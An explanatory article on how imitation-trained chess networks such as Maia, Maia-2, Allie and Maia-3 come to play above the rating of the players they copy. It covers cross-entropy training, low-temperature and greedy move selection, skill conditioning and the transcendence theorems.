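# How imitation-trained models outperform their demonstrators: skill conditioning and low-temperature sampling in chess and beyond

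## How an imitation model learns and chooses a move

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded behaviour. In chess, a neural network learns from an archive of human games to predict a player's next move, with no reward for winning and no list of good moves. Such a network can outplay the people it copies, although one would expect it to play about as well as they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on games by players rated up to 1000, and it played at a rating of about 1500 (nearer 1450 by one of their own figures).

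The ratings are from Lichess, a free online chess server. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) that the mean rating there was 1525 and that about 5% of players were rated below 1000. So the network learned from roughly the weakest 5% of players on the site and came to play at about the site's average level, which is modest for a chess program. But it is nearly 500 points stronger than the best players it learned from, and that gap needs explaining.

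The people or programs whose behaviour a model copies are its demonstrators. Many papers call them "experts", even when they are beginners.

### Learning by prediction

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that imitation learning does not generally aim to outperform the expert it imitates, and that methods which do aim for this add some further mechanism. The chess network was trained without any such mechanism. It used behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which treats copying as an ordinary prediction problem.

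Training runs as follows. The network receives a position, or the list of moves that led to it, and outputs a probability for each possible next move. The training program looks up the move that the human played and computes a penalty, which is large if the network gave that move a low probability. It then adjusts the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that shrinks the penalty, and goes on to the next batch of positions. This penalty is the cross-entropy loss. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper that applies the same method to job scheduling, writes it as

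$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)]$$

Here $s$ is a position, $a$ is the move the human made in it, $D$ is the archive, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the archive, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network with parameters $\theta$ gives to that move. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a move the network gave a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 for a move it gave a probability of 0.01.

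The loss formula does not include the quality of play. If a beginner left the queen where a pawn could take it, the network gets a lower loss for predicting that move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who trained networks of this kind to imitate Lichess players, describe the aim as answering "What move will a human play?", whereas most chess programs are built to find the best move.

Suppose a position appears in a thousand games, and the players chose move A in 600 of them, B in 300 and C in 100. A network that outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90 on these games. A network that puts 0.98 on A and 0.01 on each of the others has a loss of 1.85, because it gave such low probabilities to the moves played in the other 400 games. The true proportions give the lowest possible loss. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains why this holds in general.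 The loss is the sum of the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between data and model. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two agree.

The proportions pool the habits of many people. Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that demonstrator $i$ plays move $y$ in position $x$, and let $k$ demonstrators supply equal shares of the data. A perfect learner then ends up, as Zhang and colleagues note, with

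$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

which is the plain average of the demonstrators' move probabilities. If one player always chooses A, and another chooses A one time in five and B otherwise, the network learns 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and so plays like neither of them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, make the same point about language models, which people are apt to think of as a person although training fits them to a group. They also drop the equal shares. In their version a demonstrator's weight depends on how likely that demonstrator is to meet the input in question, so a player who opens every game with the same gambit counts for more in the positions that follow from it.

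A chess network that outputs probabilities averages how often its demonstrators chose each move, rather than averaging the moves themselves. If they split between two moves, both remain available, each with a probability that reflects its share. Averaging the actions themselves can cause failures in robotics. If half the demonstrators steer left of an obstacle and half steer right, a model that outputs the mean direction hits it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, treats averaging distinct strategies as a separate error from fitting the data poorly.

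The perfect learner in these formulas has unlimited data and can fit any function. In real chess, most games reach a position after about move 15 that no earlier game contained, so a lookup table of past moves would be useless there. A neural network still gives an answer because it represents similar positions in similar ways and applies what it learned from one to another. Aboulalaâ gives this as a reason to fit a model even when the raw frequencies are available. In the middle of a game, then, "the average of the demonstrators" is an estimate of what they would have played, and only experiments can show how closely the network's estimate follows that average.

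There is some reason to expect an imitation model to play worse than its demonstrators, because one uncharacteristic move can lead to a position they never reached, where the model's next prediction is less accurate. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe how small errors accumulate in this way, and *Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the model acts on its own predictions.

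### From probabilities to a move

A trained network supplies probabilities, and a separate rule has to pick the move. The simplest rule is a weighted lottery, which in the example above plays A six times in ten, B three times and C once. This reproduces the demonstrators' habits, mistakes included. Temperature, written $T$, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the lottery. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

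$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the third row below.

| Temperature | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Changing $T$ never changes the ranking of the moves. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches 1. Always choosing that move is called greedy play. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software uses greedy play instead, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems. Zhang and colleagues state their theory using a variant of the formula that exponentiates the probabilities themselves, divided by $T$. The two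 versions differ at intermediate temperatures but agree as $T$ approaches zero.

The network's probabilities average over its demonstrators, so greedy play amounts to a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues call it a majority vote, though the chosen move needs only more support than any other.

The effect over a whole game can be large. Aboulalaâ gives an example from text, where a small chance of an implausible word at every step makes at least one such word almost certain in a long passage. Similarly, suppose that in every chess position the network assigns a total probability of 3% to serious mistakes, none of which is ever the most probable move. Over 40 moves, sampling produces at least one of these mistakes with a probability of $1 - 0.97^{40}$, or about 70%, while greedy play produces none. This advantage depends on the most probable move being sound. If 60% of the demonstrators fall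 into the same trap, greedy play falls into it every time.

The greedy rule is unpopular for generating text because always taking the likeliest word makes prose flat and repetitive. Chess is scored only by the result of the game, so variety in the moves has no value in itself.

The network in the opening example writes its moves one character at a time, so temperature acts on characters rather than whole moves. Suppose the pawn move e4 has a probability of 0.4 and three different knight moves have 0.2 each. In chess notation every knight move begins with the letter N, so N has a probability of 0.6 as the first character. Choosing the most likely character at each step then produces a knight move, even though e4 is the most likely move.

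### What a rating measures

A chess rating estimates a player's strength from results. In the system that Arpad Elo devised, the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, with a win counting as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the expected score of player A against player B as

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

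where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. For a player rated 1100 who meets one rated 1500, the exponent is 1 and the expected score is 1/11, or about 0.09: nine points from a hundred games. For a player rated 1000 it is about 0.05. If the imitation network really does play at 1500, then, even the strongest of its demonstrators should score only about one point in twenty games against it.

Lichess rates players with Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system. Its inventor, Glickman, argues in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000) that Elo's weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise, when some rest on far better evidence than others. Glicko-2 gives each rating an uncertainty, which grows when a player's results are erratic and shrinks as they become consistent. Lichess starts every new player at 1500. A chess network's rating is also uncertain,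 so evidence that the network outperforms its demonstrators requires a rating advantage larger than that uncertainty.

Ratings are relative to the pool of people who play one another. The Lichess help page *Chess rating systems* warns that ratings from different sites can't be compared directly, because the sites use different formulas and have different players. A scale can also change within one organisation. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, compressed its ratings in March 2024 to bring actual results back into line with the expected-score formula. Under the adjustment that Milvang gives for players rated between 1000 and 2000, a rating of 1000 became 1400 with no change in the player's skill. A network's rating of 1500 can therefore be compared with its demonstrators' rating of 1000 only if both are on the same scale.

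### Beating the best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues gave the name transcendence to the case where a model outperforms the demonstrators it learned from, and they define it exactly. Assign a reward to every possible move in every position, and let $R(f)$ be the average reward that a player $f$ earns over a set of test positions. A model $\hat f$ transcends its demonstrators $f_1, \dots, f_k$ if

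$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

To meet the definition, a model must score higher than the best single demonstrator. If three demonstrators score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the model must score more than 0.8. A score of 0.6 would beat their mean of 0.5 and two of the three demonstrators, but would not meet the definition. Abreu and colleagues keep this definition in their later work. The chess experiments use a rating instead of the reward, and a ceiling on the ratings in the training data instead of the best demonstrator's score, so a network with a ceiling of 1000 has to play reliably above 1000.

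Because the condition concerns an average over many positions, a model can meet it without finding any move that its demonstrators could not have found. It may just play their good moves more consistently than any of them did. On this reading, the demonstrators' errors vary between people and between games, so a vote among the demonstrators cancels the errors out. Zhang and colleagues call this "just denoising of errors". The rival reading is that training has turned the network into an agent that aims to play well, rather than one that only estimates what its demonstrators would do.

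## Chess models built to play at a chosen rating

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues named the effect in 2024, but it could already be seen on Lichess, which has hosted Maia since 2020. Maia is a family of networks that imitate human players at particular ratings. Its developers noticed that each network played better than the people whose games it had learned from.

### Nine networks for nine rating bands

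Chess programs have long been too strong for people to enjoy playing, so chess sites weaken them, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they can search. Maia grew out of players' complaint that the weakened programs were easier to beat but no more human. To test this, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took positions from Lichess games and ran 15 versions of Stockfish, the reigning computer champion at the time, with search depths from 1 to 15. They measured each version's move-matching accuracy, which is how often it chose the move that the human had played.

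Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version matched 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones. One of the strongest versions was the best at predicting even fairly weak players, although it plays far better than they do. Stockfish loses more games when its search is shallow, but not in the way people lose them.

Leela Chess Zero did somewhat better. It is an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its strongest version matched up to 46% of human moves, but no version was specific to one skill level. One matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

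Maia's developers used Leela's type of network but trained it on human games instead of self-play games. They trained nine separate networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, each on 12 million games between players in that band. Each network does no search and greedily plays the move it rates most likely. When the developers added a small search, accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

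The test positions came from separate games, 10,000 per band. The developers left out the first five moves by each side, which many players have memorized, and all moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. The table shows which players each program matched best.

| Program | Band it matched best | Accuracy on that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
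| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |

An accuracy of 50% is better than it sounds, because the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. Each Maia model is most accurate for players near its own rating band and less accurate for players rated higher or lower, a pattern that neither Stockfish nor Leela shows. However, each model's accuracy tends to peak one band above its own. This may be because 1200-rated players choose the most common move of 1100-rated players more reliably than the 1100-rated players do, which would fit the idea that a vote among weak players resembles a slightly better player. Better players may also just be easier to predict, and the accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

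Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) reports that many human mistakes are typical of a particular rating level. This surprised the developers, because human play might have been a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often. Random blunders can't be predicted, so a network would have had no 1100-rated style to learn. In one example position, White has a tempting pawn move, b6, which attacks the queen but throws away most of White's advantage. The four Maias from 1100 to 1400 all predict b6, while those from 1500 upwards predict the correct capture, bxa6.

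A vote can't remove a mistake like that if most 1100-rated players make it, but such shared mistakes seem to be the minority. The developers looked at blunders, meaning moves that reduce winning chances by at least 10 percentage points, and found that Maia predicted the exact blunder about a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, it chose a different move. That move may also have been bad, but a greedy imitator could still avoid many of its demonstrators' errors.

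### Stronger than the players it copies

*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, a Lichess guest post by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, says that each Maia plays above the rating range it was trained on. They write that playing Maia 1100 is "more like playing a committee of 1100-rated players" than playing one of them, because the players' idiosyncratic mistakes average out. They add that plenty of human-like blunders remain.

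This is the denoising account, several years before anyone stated it formally. The next section gives the proof that such a vote can help. The gain depends both on training, which pools the opinions of many players, and on Maia's greedy play, since sampling would bring back the players' individual mistakes. The post mentions only the first of these. Anderson and colleagues offered the committee as an explanation but did not report an experiment testing it, such as a match between a greedy Maia 1100 and one that samples its moves.

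Maia 1100 has had higher ratings on Lichess than the players it learned from. Those players were rated between 1100 and 1199. The page for the bot's Lichess account, *maia1*, has shown ratings of 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical, which are Lichess's separately rated categories for fast, medium and slow games. These ratings are roughly 230 to 380 points above the top of the training band, and by the Elo formula the bot should score roughly 80 to 90% against the best players it learned from.

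The gain seems to vanish for the highest-rated Maias. A Lichess blogger, jk_182, wanted to use the Maias to grade mistakes, so that a wrong move chosen by Maia 1400 but not by Maia 1500 would count as a 1400-level mistake. But the networks mostly agreed with one another, and occasionally a lower-rated Maia found a move that a higher-rated one missed. The blogger therefore tested three of them on 20,552 tactical puzzles from Lichess, each of which people had attempted at least 20,000 times, and reported the results in *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*. When only the first move had to be right, Maia 1100 performed at a rating of 1411, Maia 1500 at 1434 and Maia 1900 at 1435. When the whole solution had to be right, the figures were 1336, 1362 and 1363.

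Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 copy players rated 800 points apart, but on puzzles the networks differ by less than 30 points. The blogger suspected a fault in the test, looked up the two bots on Lichess, and found that their ratings there were also within 200 points of each other. If the weaker bot's ratings at that time resembled the three given above, the Maia 1900 bot was rated below 1800, lower than the players it copies. Anderson and colleagues' remark that each Maia plays above its band would then hold for the weakest Maia but not the strongest.

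Two things could narrow the range in this way. The first is that the networks choose the same moves most of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared five of them and found that any two agreed in 65% to 79% of positions. Even the lowest figure, for Maia 1100 and Maia 1900, was higher than the agreement between any Maia and any version of Leela or Stockfish. If 1100-rated and 1900-rated players usually favour the same move, then networks that always play the favourite move of either group will play much alike.

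The second is that strong players get part of their strength from calculating variations at the board, and a network that does no search can only estimate the result. Puzzles probably exaggerate this weakness, since almost all of them are positions where calculation helps. Maia 1100, which is trained on weaker players, gains from the vote because their mistakes are scattered and it has less calculation to imitate.

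### What a bot's public rating leaves open

The ratings on Lichess come from thousands of games against people who chose to play the bots, not from a designed experiment. When Lichess displayed the ratings quoted above, maia1 was playing one rated classical game against a player with a provisional rating of 859 and another against a player rated 1925. Provisional ratings are rough estimates, and they partly determine the rating of a bot that plays many newcomers.

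Time controls also matter. The game with the 859-rated player started with 45 seconds per side and added three minutes after every move, which Lichess counts as classical chess. Few of the games Maia learned from can have used a time control like that. In ordinary fast games, human players lose on time or blunder in the last seconds, and an 1100 rating partly reflects those losses. Maia needs only a fraction of a second per move. Its training data also seem to include fewer moves made in time trouble than its demonstrators played, because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg removed such moves from the test games and prepared the training games in a similar way. Some of maia1's lead over its rating band may therefore come from never being short of time, which is unrelated to averaging.

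Repetition biases a bot's rating in the other direction. A greedy program gives the same reply whenever the same position and history come up, unless its operators add some variety. An opponent who finds a winning line can therefore repeat it to gain rating points, and a stronger bot with a mistake in a popular opening might lose many points this way. This is one possible reason the Maia 1900 bot's rating was so close to the Maia 1100 bot's.

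The figures are also not all on the same scale. Blitz, rapid and classical ratings are calculated from separate groups of games, and puzzle ratings from matching people against puzzles, so 1411 on puzzles and 1411 in blitz may not mean the same strength. The puzzle scores are good evidence that the Maias resemble one another, but weak evidence of whether Maia 1100 would beat an 1100-rated human.

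### One network with the rating as an input

Later systems used skill conditioning, replacing the nine networks with one that takes the player's rating as an input along with the position. The network is trained on games labeled with the players' ratings, so it can learn how the choice of move changes with rating. A user then enters a rating, and the network predicts the move a player of that level would make.

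*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a single model for all ratings, mainly to make predictions consistent across skill levels. The original Maia models were trained separately, so for the same position they could predict a good move at one level, a terrible one at the next and a good one again after that. People don't improve like that, so a teaching tool built on such predictions would give strange advice.

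Maia-2 sorts players into categories: one for everybody rated up to 1000, one for each 100 points above that, and one for everybody above 2000. Each category has its own vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The first part of the network analyses the position without any information about the players and produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each pick out some pattern on the board. The ratings come in at the next stage, attention, where the network decides how much weight each feature map should get. Attention compares "queries" with "keys", and Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

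$$Q^* = Q + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W^*$$

Here $Q$ is the query computed from the position, $e_a$ and $e_o$ are the vectors for the player to move and the opponent, $\oplus$ joins them end to end, and $W^*$ is a matrix that training adjusts. A different rating thus leads the same network to weigh the same features of the position differently. (Studies of what changes inside Maia-2 and its successor belong to a later section.)

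Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million rapid games. It matched 53.3% of players' moves, averaged over three groups from skilled to master, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia. Consistency improved more. The share of positions in which the probability of the correct move rose at every step up the rating scale went from 1% with the original Maias to 27% with Maia-2.

Maia-2's top predicted move changes little with the rating. Moving the player's rating from one end of the scale to the other, with the opponent's held fixed, changed the prediction in at most 22% of positions, so a greedy Maia-2 would usually choose the same move at its lowest and highest settings. Changing only the opponent's rating altered the prediction in at most 6%. The original Maia models agreed with each other less often, and some of that disagreement may have arisen because they were trained separately.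 Tang and colleagues also ran a live trial on Lichess, in which they randomly assigned human challengers to Maia or Maia-2. The challengers asked for another game 41.2% of the time with Maia-2 and 40.3% with Maia. The trial did not measure how strongly Maia-2 plays at each setting, which would be useful to know.

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a model that treats a chess game as a text whose words are moves. Allie is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. It predicts the next move, how long a human would think, and who will win, and it can resign.

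Allie's developers saw two problems with giving each rating its own vector. Any exact rating would have few games, and nothing would indicate to the network that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. They instead used only two vectors, a weak one for a rating of 500 and a strong one for 3000, and mixed them according to the player's rating. A player rated 1750, halfway between the two, gets an equal mixture.

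The newest Maia model, Maia-3, does the same with different endpoints. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained it on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025 (*Chessformer*, 2026). Its network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and receives the current position and the previous seven. The systems compare as follows on the test positions that Allie's developers assembled.

| System | Parameters | Search | Moves matched |
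|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest of the nine) | 92 million in all | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | no | 55.7% |
| Allie with adaptive search | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | no | 57.1% |

Johnson found a similar ordering on new data in *Nova*, a 2026 announcement of his own imitation engine. He used 600,000 positions from March 2026. The version of Maia-3 available on the Maia website matched the human move in 54.8% of them, Nova in 54.6% and Maia-2 in 50.3%.

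These percentages don't measure playing strength. A perfect imitator of 1100-rated players would predict their moves with the highest possible accuracy and, if it sampled its moves, would play at 1100. A conditioned network's strength has to be measured by having it play games.

### Allie's games against people

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues did this on a fairly large scale. Over several weeks, 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against five systems: four versions of Allie, and a combination of the original Maias that always used the one closest to the opponent's rating. The aim was an even match at every level. To score it, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues sorted the games into groups by the humans' ratings, 200 points wide, and computed the skill calibration error for each group $B$:

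$$\mathrm{SCE}(B) = |\,\text{SystemElo}(B) - \text{HumanElo}(B)\,|$$

HumanElo is the average rating of the people in the group. SystemElo is the system's performance rating against them, calculated from its score using a FIDE table. A system that scores half the points performs at its opponents' level and has an error of zero, while one that scores three quarters performs 193 points above them.

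| System | Rating requested | Choice of move | Mean error | Against 1100s | Against 2500s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | nearest band | by network alone | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled | opponent's | temperature 1 | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy | always 2500 | most likely move | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | opponent's | 50 trial lines per move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
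| Allie, adaptive search | opponent's | more lines in harder positions | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

The column for 1100-rated opponents provides the closest test here of the committee explanation. Sampled Allie, which draws its moves at a temperature of 1, performed at 1134, almost exactly the requested level. This is expected from a good imitator that keeps its demonstrators' mistakes. Maia, which by design plays its most likely move, performed at 1251. The committee explanation predicts a difference in this direction, and the size is plausible. But Maia and Allie also differ in their networks and training data, so temperature may not explain the whole difference.

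The lead of about 150 points is also much smaller than one would infer from maia1's public blitz rating. Both figures come from blitz games on Lichess, but the trial opponents were rated around 1100, whereas maia1's public opponents could have any rating. Quoting the public rating as the size of the effect would be a mistake.

Greedy Allie's performance rating of 1799 against 1100-rated players is hard to interpret because two settings changed at once. The model played its most likely move, and it imitated 2500-rated players regardless of its opponent. The result shows that the combination is strong, but not how much each setting contributed. The rating is also sensitive to single games, since by the Elo formula it corresponds to about 98 points from a hundred games, and one extra loss would shift it noticeably.

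Against 2500-rated opponents, however, sampled Allie also had a requested rating of about 2500, so the two versions differed in little except how they chose moves. Greedy play performed at 2260 and sampling at 2136, a difference of about 120 points for the same network with nearly the same request. This is the trial's cleanest evidence on temperature, although Zhang, Jacob and colleagues don't single out the comparison and give no margin of error for it in their summary.

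Even with those 120 points, greedy Allie was about 240 points weaker than the players it imitated. The networks without search did about as well as their opponents up to a rating of about 2100, but did worse above that. Against opponents above 2400, sampled Allie scored 11.1% and Maia 12.5%, and greedy Allie lost three quarters of its games. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues conclude that without search Allie does not reach the level of players rated 2000 and above, and describe it losing pieces in ways that such players don't.

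Monroe and colleagues' analysis of Maia-3's errors helps explain why copying works at 1100 and fails at 2500. They distinguish uncertainty that no model could remove, because people are inconsistent, from uncertainty that a better model could remove. Weak play has a lot of the first kind because it is erratic, and little of the second because it is too unsophisticated for a network to miss much. Strong play is consistent but hard to understand. Monroe and colleagues were explaining prediction accuracy, but their account also fits playing strength rather well. When demonstrators are erratic, a vote among them can cancel many scattered mistakes. When they are consistent and deep, the vote has less to cancel, and the network adds mistakes of its own by failing to follow their reasoning.

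On this view, averaging makes a greedy imitator stronger, imperfect copying makes it weaker, and its final strength depends on which effect is larger. The trial fits this at both ends of the rating range. At 1100, sampled Allie played at about its target rating, so imperfect copying had hardly weakened it. At 2500, sampled Allie fell more than 350 points short, and greedy play recovered about a third of that loss.

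Players' comments after their games suggest how the points were lost. A 2038-rated opponent of sampled Allie wrote that a dropped piece "seemed to come out of nowhere", as can happen when sampling selects a low-probability move. A 2008-rated opponent of greedy Allie reported that it played all the best moves from move 21 onwards. Both players knew they were facing a program, and two comments prove nothing, but they match the difference that the theory predicts.

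Search closed the remaining gap. The adaptive version of Allie tries out about 50 continuations per move on average, and tries more of them where it predicts that a human would think for longer. It compares them using Allie's own forecast of the result, so all its chess knowledge still comes from human games. Against 2500-rated players it performed at 2528. The fixed version, which does the same average amount of search but spreads it evenly over the moves, reached only 2318. Unlike the committee's vote, which combines choices made without looking ahead, search lets the program reject a move because of what would follow.

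Greedy Allie also shows how much a performance rating depends on the opposition. With the same settings for everyone, it performed at 1799 against weak players and at 2260 against strong ones. Similarly, Maia 1900 performed at 2138 against 2500-rated opponents, although the puzzle blogger had found the public bot's rating to be within 200 points of maia1's. The choice of opponents alone could explain a network's apparent advantage of 100 or 200 points over its demonstrators, unless both were rated in the same kind of games.

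### Temperature and requested rating as separate settings

Greedy Allie combined two ways of getting stronger play from an imitation model: asking it to imitate better players and removing the randomness from its choice of move. The engine in the *Maia-3* repository from CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia, separates them. Users can independently set the rating of the player to move, the opponent's rating and the temperature, with 0 for greedy play. Anyone could therefore test the committee explanation on a single network by keeping the requested rating at 1100, lowering the temperature in steps and measuring the engine's strength in games.

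"Maia-3 at 1500" also doesn't fully describe an opponent unless the temperature is given. At a temperature of 1, the model should play roughly like a 1500-rated human, to the extent that it copies such players accurately. At 0, it plays the move that a group of them would choose by vote.

Johnson had to deal with this when he built Nova, since he wanted each opponent's strength to match its labelled rating. He left the network's predictions unchanged and added a filter that, at each target rating, randomly removes some low-quality moves unless the network has high confidence in them. He then ran thousands of games between versions of Nova to find their relative strength, and adjusted the labels to match Chess.com blitz ratings. Like a low temperature, the filter tends to remove improbable blunders but keep common ones. Unlike temperature, it requires a judgement about which moves are bad,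 so any strength Nova gains from it doesn't come from imitation alone.

KataGo, a strong open-source program for the board game Go, has included a comparable human-imitation network since July 2024. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as trained to predict the moves of human players of all ranks and from different periods, so a user can ask for the style of professionals in a given year. In the example settings, KataGo imitates players of 5 kyu, an intermediate amateur rank, but users can change this. The developers suggest using the network to estimate someone's rank or to pick out mistakes that a slightly better player would have avoided. *Extra Networks* gives no figures for playing strength at different temperatures, so it doesn't document the effect that the chess systems show.

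### Asking for a rating that no human has

A network that accepts a rating as a number will accept any number. Maia-3 turns a rating $k$ into a vector $e_k$ by mixing two vectors that it learned in training:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

The weak vector stands for a rating of 0 and the strong one for 5000, which Monroe and colleagues describe as engine level. A request for 1000 gives 80% weak and 20% strong, and a request for 2500 gives equal parts. Rearranging the formula shows what the rating does:

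$$e_k = e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,(e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}})$$

All the ratings lie on one straight line, and each extra point moves the vector by the same small step in the same direction.

Human ratings cover only part of this line, roughly 500 to 3000 according to Monroe and colleagues, so the share of the strong vector in training ran from about 10% to about 60%. The network never received the pure strong vector, and this part of the training data contained no engine games to give that vector a meaning. Nothing in training therefore makes the network play like an engine at the point labeled "engine level."

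A request for a rating of 3500 would then combine 30% of the weak vector with 70% of the strong one. This mixture lies between the two endpoints, but the request is still outside the data because the training games include no humans rated 3500. With Allie's endpoints, the formula would call for 120% of the strong vector and minus 20% of the weak one, which would make the extrapolation obvious.

A step along the line past 2500 might improve play further. Between 1000 and 2500, each step makes the network drop some mistakes and prefer some better moves. If the network represents skill as something that increases steadily, another step might do the same and produce better moves than those of its best demonstrators. This improvement would come from continuing a trend between groups of players and would have little to do with the vote.

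The case against extrapolating to a rating of 3500 is that training never checked the network's output there. The layers that process the rating vector are nonlinear, and many functions that agree between 500 and 3000 differ at 3500. The network might keep playing like a 2900-rated human, or it might play nonsense. Even a network that learned the trend perfectly would face the problem Allie had against strong players. Allie lacked calculation at high levels, and a higher rating input doesn't add any search.

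Move-matching accuracy can't show whether a model plays at superhuman strength when asked for a superhuman rating, because there are no moves by 3500-rated humans to match. Testing this would require the model to play games at requested ratings that rise past 3000, with the temperature held fixed. The developers have not encouraged such requests. Maia Chess, the project's website, offers ratings from 600 to 2600, and CSSLab warns in *Maia3 79M* that its largest network is not intended for maximum playing strength.

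In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) tested requests for ratings below any in the training data. Their system takes instructions in ordinary English, including the rating to imitate. They kept a strong Leela network unchanged and trained additional parts to steer its choice of move according to the instructions. Within the range of the data, the probabilities of the leading moves changed smoothly with the requested rating. Lichess did not allow ratings below 600 when the training games were played, so the system had no examples of weaker play. When Siu and Istead requested ratings far below 600, the predictions drifted part of the way back towards stronger play.

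If the trend had continued, a request for 200 should have produced worse moves than a request for 600. Siu and Istead suspect that the frozen Leela network has more influence at ratings outside the training data. Maia-3 is not built on a strong engine, so it may behave differently, and Siu and Istead examined only their system's predictions, without having it play any games. Still, their conditioned chess network responded smoothly throughout the human range and reversed direction outside it, which is a reason not to assume that a request for 3500 would produce a 3500-rated player.

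## What can be proved about beating every demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues formalized the committee explanation as theorems. They proved that sampling from a perfect imitator at temperature 1 never beats the best demonstrator, but greedy play can, depending on how the demonstrators' mistakes are distributed.

An example with two imaginary players illustrates the theorems. Both face a position where one good move earns a reward of 1 and two blunders, L and R, earn nothing. Each player finds the good move 40% of the time. Otherwise, the first always plays L and the second always plays R. A network trained on equal amounts of data from both learns the average of their behavior, playing the good move 40% of the time and each blunder 30% of the time.

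| | Good move | Blunder L | Blunder R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second player | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Network | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each player blunders more than half the time. But the good move is still the network's most likely output, at 40%, because the remaining 60% is split between two different blunders.

### Sampling at a temperature of 1

In the theory, positions come one at a time from some distribution, and one of the $k$ demonstrators, chosen at random, supplies the move for each. With unlimited data, the learner ends up with their average, $\bar f$. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for playing move $y$ in position $x$, then a player $f$ has an expected reward in that position of

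$$r_x(f) = \sum_y f(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

and $R(f)$ is the average of this over the test positions. The first theorem takes one line:

$$R(\bar f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k f_i(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The middle step swaps the order of the sums, which works because the reward is linear in the probabilities, so doubling a move's probability doubles its contribution to the reward. The last step holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

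Sampling from the network is like picking a demonstrator at random before every move and letting that player choose it. The network's score is therefore the demonstrators' mean score. In the example it is 0.4, the same as each player's. If the demonstrators differ in strength, the network does worse than the best of them.

### Lowering the temperature

At a temperature of 0.5, the network's probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09 before rescaling, and the good move's share rises to 0.16/0.34, or 47%. At 0.1 it is about 90%, and greedy play finds the good move every time, even though the two players the network learned from each find it only 40% of the time.

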